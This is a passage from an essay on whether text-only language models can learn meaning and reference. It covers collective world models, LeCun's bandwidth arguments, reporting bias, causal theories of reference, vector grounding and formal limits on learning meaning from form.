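D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is 0 when they are the same. E is an average over the inferred representations, and Σₖ adds up the terms for everyone. The part before the sum measures how much information it takes to encode people's representations in a message, much like complexity in the information bottleneck. Inside the sum, the E term measures how badly each person predicts their own observations. The D term measures the gap between what people conclude from their senses and what the message would lead them to believe. If a neighbour hears "The dog is outside" but sees an empty lawn, that gap is large. She can close it by supposing the dog is behind the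 shed, or the neighbours can change what they say.

Taniguchi and colleagues then treat each sentence in a body of text as a sample that depends on everyone's observations and actions over time:

m ~ q(m | all xₖ and aₖ)

A language model receives the sentences but not the observations. Training it to predict the next token gives it a distribution p_LM(m) that approximates p(m), the overall distribution of sentences. When the model processes a sentence, it forms an internal state z_LM, so the path is z₁…z_K → m → z_LM. Taniguchi and colleagues argue that because only words connect people's representations to the model's internal states, a model that predicts the words well must have internal states that relate to one another as people's representations do.

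| Step | Support for it |
|---|---|
| People infer situations from their own observations | Assumed, in line with a well-known theory of perception |
| Communities settle on signs that combine their members' representations | Proved for the naming game, assumed for real conversation |
| Each sentence is a sample that depends on the community's experience | Assumed |
| Next-token training approximates the distribution of sentences | Follows from the training objective |
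| The model's internal states share the structure of people's representations | Argued for but not proved |

Taniguchi and colleagues say it is an open question whether real conversation works like the naming game, although in one experiment the game's rule predicted well how often people accepted the names their partners proposed.

The assumption about sampling looks more doubtful. A sentence usually has one writer, who has seen very little of what the community has seen. It would be more realistic to pick a writer at random and then sample a sentence from that writer's beliefs. A large corpus would still pool many people's experience, but a model trained on it would approximate a mixture of partial and conflicting views rather than one shared view.

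The conclusion about structure is also too strong. Training a model to predict text rewards it only for tracking differences that affect the words. Taniguchi and colleagues claim only that text prediction recovers how people's representations relate to one another, not anyone's particular representations, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. They expect the same process to explain why language models and vision models come to resemble each other.

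Taniguchi (2025) also argues, in the short commentary *Beyond Individuals*, that next-word prediction is the most effective way to learn language. That may be true for a system that has only text, but children learn from a tiny fraction as many words, with help from other people and a visible world.

### An index without its entries

Xie and Alanwar describe the same process from the listener's side. They treat a word as an index into a codebook, which in information theory is a table of codes that the sender and receiver share. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. The listener fills in the box on wheels from their own entry for "car". Text contains the indices and the relations among them, but the content of the entries stays with the listener, who acquired it through the senses.

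Image compression shows how much detail a receiver can supply. Xie and Alanwar cite a system that reduces a picture to a caption and a little extra information, at 0.003 bits per pixel, and then generates a realistic version of the picture. At that rate, a picture with a million pixels would take 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. Most of the detail in the new picture comes from what the generator learned from other pictures.

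On this account, a text-only model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it has to estimate their content from neighbouring entries. Taniguchi and colleagues make a similar point about recovering relations without particular representations, and Xie and Alanwar treat the two accounts as descriptions of the same thing.

However, relations and content are hard to separate. "Box on wheels" is supposed to be the content of "car", yet people write a great deal about boxes and wheels. Xie and Alanwar also describe an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly referred to the same abstract figure. One pair first described it as a person ice skating with both arms held out in front, and ended with just "the ice skater". A reader would learn little about the figure's appearance from the last round alone, but quite a lot from the whole transcript. Large collections of text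 contain many descriptions like those in the early rounds, in the form of definitions, instructions and explanations for children.

Some content may be hard to put into words, however much people write. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) accepts the collective hypothesis but argues that sensations from inside the body are hard to acquire through language, even language from many people who feel them. A text-only model can learn that hunger builds up before meals and makes people irritable, but it has no bodily state of its own to connect with the word.

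### Thirty-nine bits a second

Speech looks like a very narrow channel for a world model. According to Xie and Alanwar, it carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that researchers measured, because faster languages pack less information into each syllable. By one estimate, the senses together take in about a billion bits per second, roughly 26 million times as much. Other estimates are lower, but a calculation based on recordings from guinea pig cells still gives about 10 million bits per second for a human retina, about 250,000 times the rate of speech.

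Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes a similar comparison to argue against text-only AI. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves deliver about two megabytes per second, which comes to 115 terabytes. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes. He concludes that a small child has taken in as much data by sight alone as the largest language models get from text, and that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

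The figures are rough. In another version of LeCun's calculation, which Xie and Alanwar cite, the child receives fifty times as much data as the model. More seriously, the amount of data is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from it. A screen of a million random black and white pixels, changing 25 times a second, delivers 25 million bits per second, but a viewer could watch it for years without learning anything about the world.

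Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this idea into a measure. Among models that run within a time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data with the model's help. The bits that describe the best model are the data's "epiplexity", the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. The remaining bits are noise to that learner. An animal photograph with its pixels shuffled still takes many bits to describe but has almost no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues report that their measure helps explain why training on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than training on images.

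LeCun can't easily object, because his own method depends on discarding whatever a system can't predict. He could still argue that the useful part of vision, even if small, contains things that text lacks. Epiplexity doesn't measure which tasks the structure helps with, so text could have more structure overall than vision and still be of little use for catching a falling cup.

The figure of 39 bits per second also applies to one speaker at a time. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's estimate that reading all the text on the internet would take 400,000 years. People also don't describe their raw sensations. A doctor who looks at an X-ray and says "It's broken" conveys very few bits, but those bits depend on the whole image and on years of training. Xie and Alanwar likewise attribute the limit on language to slow, deliberate thinking, which handles a few tens of bits per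 second at most, rather than to the senses.

Critics of that low figure point out that it doesn't seem to apply to the unconscious control of movement, which may use most of the nervous system's capacity. Very little of what this control involves gets into words. Most cyclists, for example, couldn't explain how they stay upright. The bandwidth objection is therefore strongest for physical skills and much weaker for facts that people can state.

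### What writers leave out

People tend not to mention what everyone knows. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of grass, whose green colour writers may leave out because readers assume it. News reports also mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme, who described this "reporting bias" in 2013, counted verbs in a huge collection of web text. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "blinked" about 390,000 times. "Inhaled" was nearly six times as common as "exhaled", although people inhale about as often as they exhale.

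Mentions of colour show the same bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text is less likely to state an object's colour if the object has one typical colour than if it comes in several.

A learner that took these frequencies at face value would misjudge how common many events are, but it may be able to correct for how often each kind of event is reported. Suppose there are 1,000 motorcycle crashes, each with a 1% chance of getting a news report, and 2 plane crashes with 500 reports each. The news will contain about 10 reports of motorcycle crashes and 1,000 of plane crashes. Dividing these totals by the average number of reports per crash, 0.01 and 500, gives about 1,000 motorcycle crashes and 2 plane crashes. Text contains clues to these rates, such as accident statistics and articles about why people are too afraid of flying.

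Larger models do seem to make some corrections of this kind. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) compared small language models with much larger ones, including GPT-3. The larger models were significantly better at naming an object's typical colour and came closer to human judgements. They too had learned only from text, so the text must have contained the information in some less direct form. The likelihood of events may be harder to learn than colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that reporting bias makes it difficult for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because how often people describe an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

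### Fiction and mistakes

Text also describes dragons, miracle cures and English-speaking unicorns in Peru. This matters less than it might seem, because different kinds of text have different patterns. If c is the kind of text, such as a news report or a fairy tale, then:

p(m) = Σ P(c) p(m | c)

Language models are trained on many kinds of text. To predict a sentence well, a model has to identify which kind it comes from, and this encourages the model to keep what happens in fairy tales separate from what happens in the news. Most of what is true of the ordinary world also holds in fiction. For example, if a witch gives a prince an apple, the prince then has the apple.

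Mistakes that everyone shares are a bigger problem. A model trained only on text from a society that believed the Sun went round the Earth would predict that text best by reproducing the belief. Taniguchi and colleagues accept something like this when they call a language model's knowledge "pseudo-objective", because it pools many subjective views.

A record sometimes contains enough information to correct the people who made it. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses largely from Tycho Brahe's written observations, although Brahe thought that the Sun went round the Earth. But Kepler was trying to explain where the planets were, and the ellipses would have been much less useful to a system trained to predict what Brahe's contemporaries would write next.

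### LeCun's alternative

In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he was surprised that predicting text worked so well, because he had spent at least ten years trying to do the same with video. He attributes the success to the limited number of possible next words, which lets a model give each one a probability. But even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, could take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits, so no model can list a probability for every possible next video frame.

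He therefore wants systems to predict a simplified representation of what comes next. His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), trains an encoder E and a predictor P together to make P(E(x), a) as close as possible to E(y), where x is what the system observes now, a is an action and y is what it observes afterwards. Such a system could represent a dog walking behind a shed while ignoring how each blade of grass moves. Training also has to prevent "collapse", in which the encoder gives the same output for every input and prediction becomes easy but useless.

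The result would be a predictive world model that an agent could use to plan, by simulating actions and choosing those that lead to its goal. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't do this because it produces tokens one after another without searching for the best answer. Some systems generate many answers and select among them, but he calls this a primitive kind of search and thinks search should take place among abstract representations, not words.

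After 12 years at Meta, LeCun left to build such systems at a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, with a reported $1 billion in funding, according to Dina. The company writes on its AMI Labs website that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." This is very close to the claim that the world model comes first, although LeCun is talking about building intelligent machines, not about what words mean.

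In an April 2026 lecture, he said that world models would have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data (Brown University, 2026). The leading language models already train on several of these, so his arithmetic about text doesn't apply to them. He objects that these models turn images into tokens and try to predict the tokens, which he says doesn't work very well.

LeCun also says in *Learning Abstractions* that developers have to train language models for every situation they may encounter. This is hard to reconcile with how well the models do in mathematics, where new problems come up all the time. LeCun could answer that a system whose proofs a computer can check is no longer a pure language model.

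IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he repeated his main argument in Seoul in October 2026. He accepted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but said that language had turned out to be easy for machines, unlike the real world. As an example, he said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice.

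The teenager has also had more than a decade of practice at seeing and moving, which supports LeCun's view that driving depends on a predictive model learned from experience. But someone who had read every driving manual and never been in a car would also drive badly, even though they knew a great deal about cars. The Collective World Model hypothesis is that text-only models have this kind of general knowledge, not that they have an agent's own predictive model, so it doesn't imply that they could drive.

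## Reference through history, use and function

Someone who has read every driving manual but never been in a car can still use the word "car" to talk about cars. Externalists about reference think this is because what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how other people use it.

Putnam described a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches by looking and knows only that both are kinds of tree. He would infer the same things from "This is an elm" as from "This is a beech". Yet if he points at an elm and says "This is a beech", he has said something false, so his word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts and use "beech" for whatever the experts take it to refer to.

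The man has no word–percept link that could fix the reference of "beech", and his word–word links don't fix it either. But somebody has to be able to recognise a beech. The perceptual account could accommodate this example by saying that a word's reference depends on the percepts of some speakers, not necessarily those of the person speaking.

### The chain back to Peano

Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a thing, in what Kripke called an initial baptism, and later speakers pick up the name from earlier speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, call the baptism an idealisation, since many words have messier origins, but they think the general picture is right.

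They illustrate it with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. If Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants at a picnic happen to trace the same sentence in the sand, they haven't said anything about anyone. On this view, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers connects it to him, and no such chain connects the ants' pattern to him.

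Suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and produces the same mistake. A common argument is that the model's "Peano" can't refer, because the model receives only the forms of words, and form alone doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the words in the training text have histories that connect them to things. Those histories could give the model's words their reference even if the model has no access to them, just as Luke can refer to Peano without knowing how the name reached him.

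The argument works only if the model counts as a link in the chain, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it does. Kripke required anyone who learns a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be undemanding, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a language model can have this intention.

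They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write fluently and sent a message about Peano, most people would probably say that he had referred to Peano. The example makes it plausible that a speaker can refer without perceiving anything except text. It is less helpful for language models because Izzy is human, and readers will readily assume that he has whatever intentions he needs in order to refer.

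In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) objects that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. The objection draws on work about how people explain why one thing is so rather than another. Such explanations can be incomplete. For example, the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than to the similar liquid on Putnam's twin Earth, without explaining why it refers to anything at all.

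### An internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy argue in *On the referential capacity of language models* that causal chains suit only a narrow class of words, mainly names and words for natural kinds such as "water". The histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to people's concepts, not to an object that someone once named. A chain of speakers could pass on the rule that "here" picks out the speaker's location, but it is unclear what location a language model has.

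They also point out that models process tokens, which may not be the kind of thing that has a history of use. One OpenAI system, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". This objection seems weak, because a fax machine breaks words into dots that mean nothing on their own, and the words printed at the other end still refer.

Their deeper objection is that people, rather than words, refer to things. They argue that a reader gets the same data from Luke's text and the ants' trail, and treats them differently only because the reader suspects that Luke meant something. A virus might have produced the text on the reader's phone. But that possibility shows only that a reader can be wrong about where a sentence came from. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the virus's sentence and Luke's have different histories, whether or not anyone notices.

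Baggio and Murphy still want to be able to judge whether what models write is true. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, it is hard to explain why "Peano taught in Bologna" is false. They suggest that the output can be *about* Peano, in the sense that it concerns the same subject as a person's words would, without the model or its words referring to him. This concedes most of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, because it allows a model's sentence to be about Peano and false.

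### The vector grounding problem

Even if a chain of speakers gives a model's words their reference, it doesn't follow that anything inside the model is about Peano. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take up this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023 and published in its final form in 2026. The paper restates Harnad's problem with vectors in place of symbols and distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding.

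| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual and motor representations, such as the look of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation understands by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to each other and leave open how any of them connects to dogs. Harnad's own solution has the same gap. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people sense and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network's words would be richly linked to percepts, but it would have learned from other beings' records of the world, as a language model does.

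On their account, an internal state refers to a thing if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about the thing, through a causal connection that may be long and indirect.
2. It has the function of carrying that information, because selection or learning favoured it for doing so.

Smoke meets the first condition, since it carries information about fire, but nobody thinks it refers to fire. If causes alone determined meaning, a symbol would also mean too many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol for dogs that a blow to the head might also trigger. The symbol should mean dogs, not blows to the head.

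The second condition is meant to exclude such cases. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Karen Neander holds, roughly, that an effect is a device's function if the device was selected for producing it. Evolution favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because they respond to edges, so it is an error when one fires and there is no edge. The same reasoning applies to Harnad's horse detector, which also responds to a realistic statue. If learning shaped the detector to pick out horses, its response to the statue is an error.

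A state can have a function and still fail often. An animal that constantly flees from shadows may be wrong most of the time, but missing a real predator would harm it far more than running needlessly.

### What feedback adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text-only models meet the information condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it. A language model adds one more link to this chain of testimony.

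The function condition is harder to meet. If a web page used in pretraining contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" is the right prediction, because success means matching the page, whether or not the page is right about Australia.

Training on human feedback changes what counts as success. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions become the rewards used to adjust the language model. When the prompt asks for Australia's capital, "Canberra" now tends to earn a higher reward than "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Internal states that help the model give true answers tend to survive this training because of the information they carry. On this account, they therefore acquire the function of carrying that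 information, and if the model later answers "Sydney", it has made an error about Australia.

However, the people who rank the answers can reward only answers they believe are correct. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney" just as strongly. So the function of the model's states may be only to produce answers that people approve of. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people's rankings usually depend on the facts. This is plausible for capital cities, but less so for questions on which the rankers are guessing.

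They also consider other sources of function. A prompt can set a temporary standard of success, for example by asking the model to match colour words with colour codes. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states whose function is to track the board. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the robot senses and does with whether it succeeds. These seem to be the clearest cases, because whether a robot picks up a cup doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

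On their account, pictures aren't enough for a model to refer. In the 2023 version, they argue that CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, probably doesn't refer, because nothing in its training supplies the right kind of function. This seems too strict. A photograph usually has the caption "a dog on a lawn" because there was a dog on a lawn. A state that tracks dogs would therefore help CLIP match images with captions, and training would favour it for that reason. Much the same is true of text prediction when the best way to predict what people wrote is to track what they were writing about.

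Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters here, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

### Identical models with different histories

If feedback is what confers reference, the account faces Søgaard's objection about the chatbot that fine-tuning left unchanged. He also imagines that someone puts the chatbot and the original model online, where other people copy them. All the copies would be identical to the last decimal, but only those descended from the chatbot would refer. Requiring fine-tuning to make some difference wouldn't help much, since a change in the hundredth decimal place of one weight could then decide whether a model refers.

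A defender of functions can answer that selection includes keeping what already works. The chatbot's internal states passed a test that the original's never went through, even though the test didn't change them. History matters in the same way for banknotes, since a perfect copy is still a forgery if the central bank didn't issue it.

But the two models will respond identically to every input, so their different histories can't help explain what either does. Anyone who wants reference to explain behaviour therefore has a good reason to agree with Søgaard. The objection is much weaker if pretraining can also confer functions, because both models went through the same pretraining.

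### Words without a speaker's intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't have these intentions. In their example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat and takes her to mean that, but most people would still judge that she said something false. So the meaning of "bat" depended at least partly on what she had in mind.

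They extend this to words in general. Any sound or mark could have meant something else, and conventions differ from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so something has to settle which convention a speaker is following. On their account, this doesn't require conscious planning. An implicit intention is enough, which they define as a connection between an internal representation and what the speaker does.

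They give several reasons to think that models lack even this. Models learn only to predict tokens, and the same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans without any indication of what its data are. They also say that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about.

That last claim is true only of the vector the model starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research in which the later vectors for an ambiguous word formed a separate cluster for each sense. If one of these later vectors represents the animal and leads the model to write "bat", the model seems to have something close to an implicit intention. But Coelho Mollo and Millière were trying to answer whether the vector does represent the animal, so the argument from intentions can't settle that question independently.

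Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful and are so useful. They argue that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, the reader takes "bats" to mean the animals because that makes the answer relevant.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how a language model's outputs could have meaning even if the model has no intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has basic meaning because of the biographer's beliefs, desires and intentions. A photocopy of the page has derivative meaning because of its causal connection to the original, even if the page fell into a faulty copier by accident.

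Language models also produce new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald consider two simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a body of text. Each "Shakespeare" it produces refers to Shakespeare, but its strings of words aren't meaningful sentences, even if one happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The other program takes that sentence and replaces the name with another from its data. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure that combines the words' meanings. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models similarly preserve the intelligibility of their training text. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) also holds that any reference in a language model would derive from human practice recorded in language.

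Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models don't respond to intelligibility itself. They imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whether a page was in English or English*, and they accept that photocopies are meaningful. Their better point is that a language model alters its sources a great deal, while a photocopier barely alters them. It is unclear how much a source can be altered before the result loses its derivative meaning.

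Lederman and Mahowald see another difficulty for the idea that all of a model's meaning is derivative. A model might write a program, invent a name for one part of it and use that name to explain how the program works. The name can't have inherited its reference from earlier text, because nobody had used it for that part before. A simple explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to that part. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if they explain its behaviour well. On that view, cases like this are evidence that language models have intentions.

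### Colours and names

Søgaard doubts that history can be the whole explanation. Language models start from random weights, so two models can learn different things from the same text. Suppose both predict "door" after "Benny slams the", but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". The first seems to understand the sentence better, although both learned from the same words with the same histories. This is a good argument about understanding but a weaker one about reference, because Mandelkern and Linzen could say that "door" refers to doors in both cases, just as "Peano" refers to Peano even when Luke is wrong about him.

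Søgaard's mixed proposal allows different words to get their reference in different ways. Proper names depend on chains of use. A man is called James because someone gave him that name, not because he fits a description. Colours are structured, with red closer to orange than to green, so the arrangement of a system's internal states can help fix what its colour words refer to.

The proposal is less clear about words such as "elm", whose chain leads back to people who could recognise the tree. But it gives text-only models a plausible way to refer to Peano, who can be named without being perceived. Whether the models' word "red" refers to red depends partly on how their internal states are arranged, and researchers can measure that arrangement.

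## Whether word–percept links can be recovered from text

The arrangement of a text-only model's internal states can help fix what its word "red" refers to only if text contains enough information about colours. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text is enough, and illustrated their argument with a story about an octopus.

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

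The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, when a bear chases A, she grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help her.

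The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives the expressions and nothing from the other side of the relation.
3. The expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. Such a system therefore can't learn meaning, however much text it has.

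Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs of an expression e and a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey. They define understanding as working out i from e. The intent can be about a bank account or an imaginary world, so it is outside language but doesn't have to concern anything physical.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a system's words mean something only if the system has learned this relation. Harnad could accept the whole argument, but each of the other accounts conflicts with some part of it.

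| Who disagrees | What they reject | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Piantadosi and Hill | Meaning is a relation to something outside language | A word's meaning is its conceptual role |
| Barenholtz | Meaning is a relation to something outside language | Words get their meaning by producing more language, imagery and action |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The system receives only expressions | Human feedback rewards chatbots for true answers |
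| Taniguchi and colleagues | Text contains too little information | Text preserves how its writers' representations relate to one another |
| Søgaard | Text contains too little information | Words in text have an arrangement similar to that of the things they refer to |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The system must learn the relation itself | Its words can inherit their reference from earlier speakers |

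Bender and Koller allow that a system may learn some meaning from training data that contain more than text, so they could agree with Coelho Mollo and Millière. The real disagreement is about how much information text contains.

Bender and Koller's bear example doesn't settle whether word–percept links can be recovered from text. When they described the emergency to GPT-2, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Language models trained on far more text than two people's telegrams now give sensible advice about bears. Many English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult, so these tests measure knowledge of the world as well as of what words mean.

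Bender and Koller also cite studies of children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not from television or radio. The children who watched television, however, saw pictures along with the words, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which had only text. These findings are better evidence that children need other people than that a learner needs percepts.

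In a second, more relevant thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, without being told which text goes with which photograph. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. They call the test unfair because nothing in the training data connects "dog" to any part of a picture, and say that this is their point. To pass, the system would have to learn from text how words relate to one another, and then use those relations to find the words' counterparts in the photographs.

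### What an assertion gives the learner

Bender and Koller make the same argument about computer programs. They argue that a system that had read all the Java code on the website GitHub would still not know how to run a program, because the code doesn't include what the programs do. Programmers also write tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which state that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller accept that these could partly connect code to its meaning, but only for a learner whose developers had enabled it to recognise the tests.

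Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far assertions could take a learner. They give it an "assertion oracle", which it can ask whether any two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if they have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise

This gives the learner much more information than real text, which covers only the questions its writers happened to address. The learner asks a finite number of questions and builds a representation of each expression. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context, and must always decide correctly, without asking the oracle anything, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the same learner and second program can do this for every language in a class, the class can be "emulated".

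Merrill and colleagues prove that emulation is possible for all strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example. To represent "7+5", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each has the same value as "7+5". The search stops at the first match, "12", and the position of "12" in the list becomes the representation. The search for "9+3" stops at the same position, which shows that the two sums are equal. Every search must end, because it will eventually reach the original expression. A similar proof covers other relations, such as entailment, if the oracle answers questions about them.

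The learner has now learned from the oracle that "7+5" and "12" have the same value, but not what that value is. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if a word's meaning is the object it refers to, a system without grounding can't understand that meaning in any direct sense. Emulation reproduces only the relations among meanings.

Even that can be impossible if values depend on context. Their example is a class of small programming languages, each with a hidden number m, which may be any whole number or infinity. Each program contains a visible number n and an expression, leq(), which is true when n is less than m. The learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" in a way that makes it possible to tell whether they have the same value for any given n.

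Suppose the algorithm asks whether the two expressions have the same value at n = 5, n = 100 and n = 1,000, and the answer is yes each time. If m is infinite, they always have the same value. If m is 1,001, they differ whenever n is 1,001 or more. The answers fit both possibilities. If the algorithm asks about more values of n and the answer is always yes, any finite m larger than all of those values will still fit, as will an infinite m. So no algorithm can emulate the whole class. The result doesn't apply to a single language whose m is known in advance, since comparing n with m is easy.

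The proof depends on requiring perfect answers for numbers of any size. Merrill and colleagues point out in a footnote that if n had an upper limit, a learner could find m quickly by halving the range with each question. Someone who could watch the programs run but not inspect m would also be unable to tell an infinite m from a very large one. The impossibility result is about what anyone can learn from finite evidence, so it isn't a good reason to think that perception succeeds where text fails.

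### Testing the assumptions on real text

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, use sentences about belief to prove that English is not strongly transparent. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although both names refer to the same man. If expressions had the same meaning in every context, swapping the names could never change what it takes for a sentence to be true. It may still be possible to emulate English, because strong transparency guarantees emulation but isn't always necessary for it.

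Wu and colleagues also trained small language models on about 820 million equations between logical formulas, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), in which both sides are false. A probe then judged whether two new formulas had the same truth value, and was right 98.8% of the time with a model built like GPT-2. When the researchers changed the language so that some symbols reversed their meaning in certain contexts, accuracy fell to 79.9%, so context dependence made meaning harder to learn but far from impossible.

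However, without trivial equations of the form a = a in the training data, the probe did no better than guessing. People seldom write that a dog is a dog, so ordinary text may lack the assertions that this kind of learner needs. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and BERT on English sentences such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". One of these can be true and the other false, even though Gagarin was the first person in space. When the sentences were made slightly more complicated, a probe of either model performed at chance. Both models date from 2018 or 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

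Real text also comes from people who disagree. Merrill and colleagues consider an oracle that answers yes if at least one writer would treat two expressions as equal. Even unlimited questions may not settle whether the expressions have the same meaning, because the oracle can answer yes when other writers disagree. Ordinary text is more helpful because it also shows how common each opinion is.

Another assumption concerns what writers bother to say. An earlier theory proposed that a language model could detect entailment because people avoid redundancy. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so the second sentence should rarely follow the first, whereas "One is orange" easily could. If x and y are sentences, p is the probability of a text and $ marks its end, the theory's test is:

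E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The first two terms measure how readily y follows x, and the last two subtract how readily y follows itself. A score near 0 means that y is as redundant after x as after itself, which suggests that x entails y.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this with probabilities from several families of language models. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Sentences were more likely to follow sentences that entailed them. Pairs in which entailment depended on "and" or "or" mostly matched the prediction.

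The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. In Wikipedia, at least 0.24% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them, and in a collection of news articles the figure was 1.88%. If writers always avoided redundancy, the figure should have been at most a few sentences in 100,000. Text therefore contains evidence of which sentences entail which, but a learner has to discover how people actually write before it can use that evidence. In the four broad collections, models that predicted text better also gave more informative scores, which suggests that they had begun to discover this.

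### When relations are enough to find the percepts

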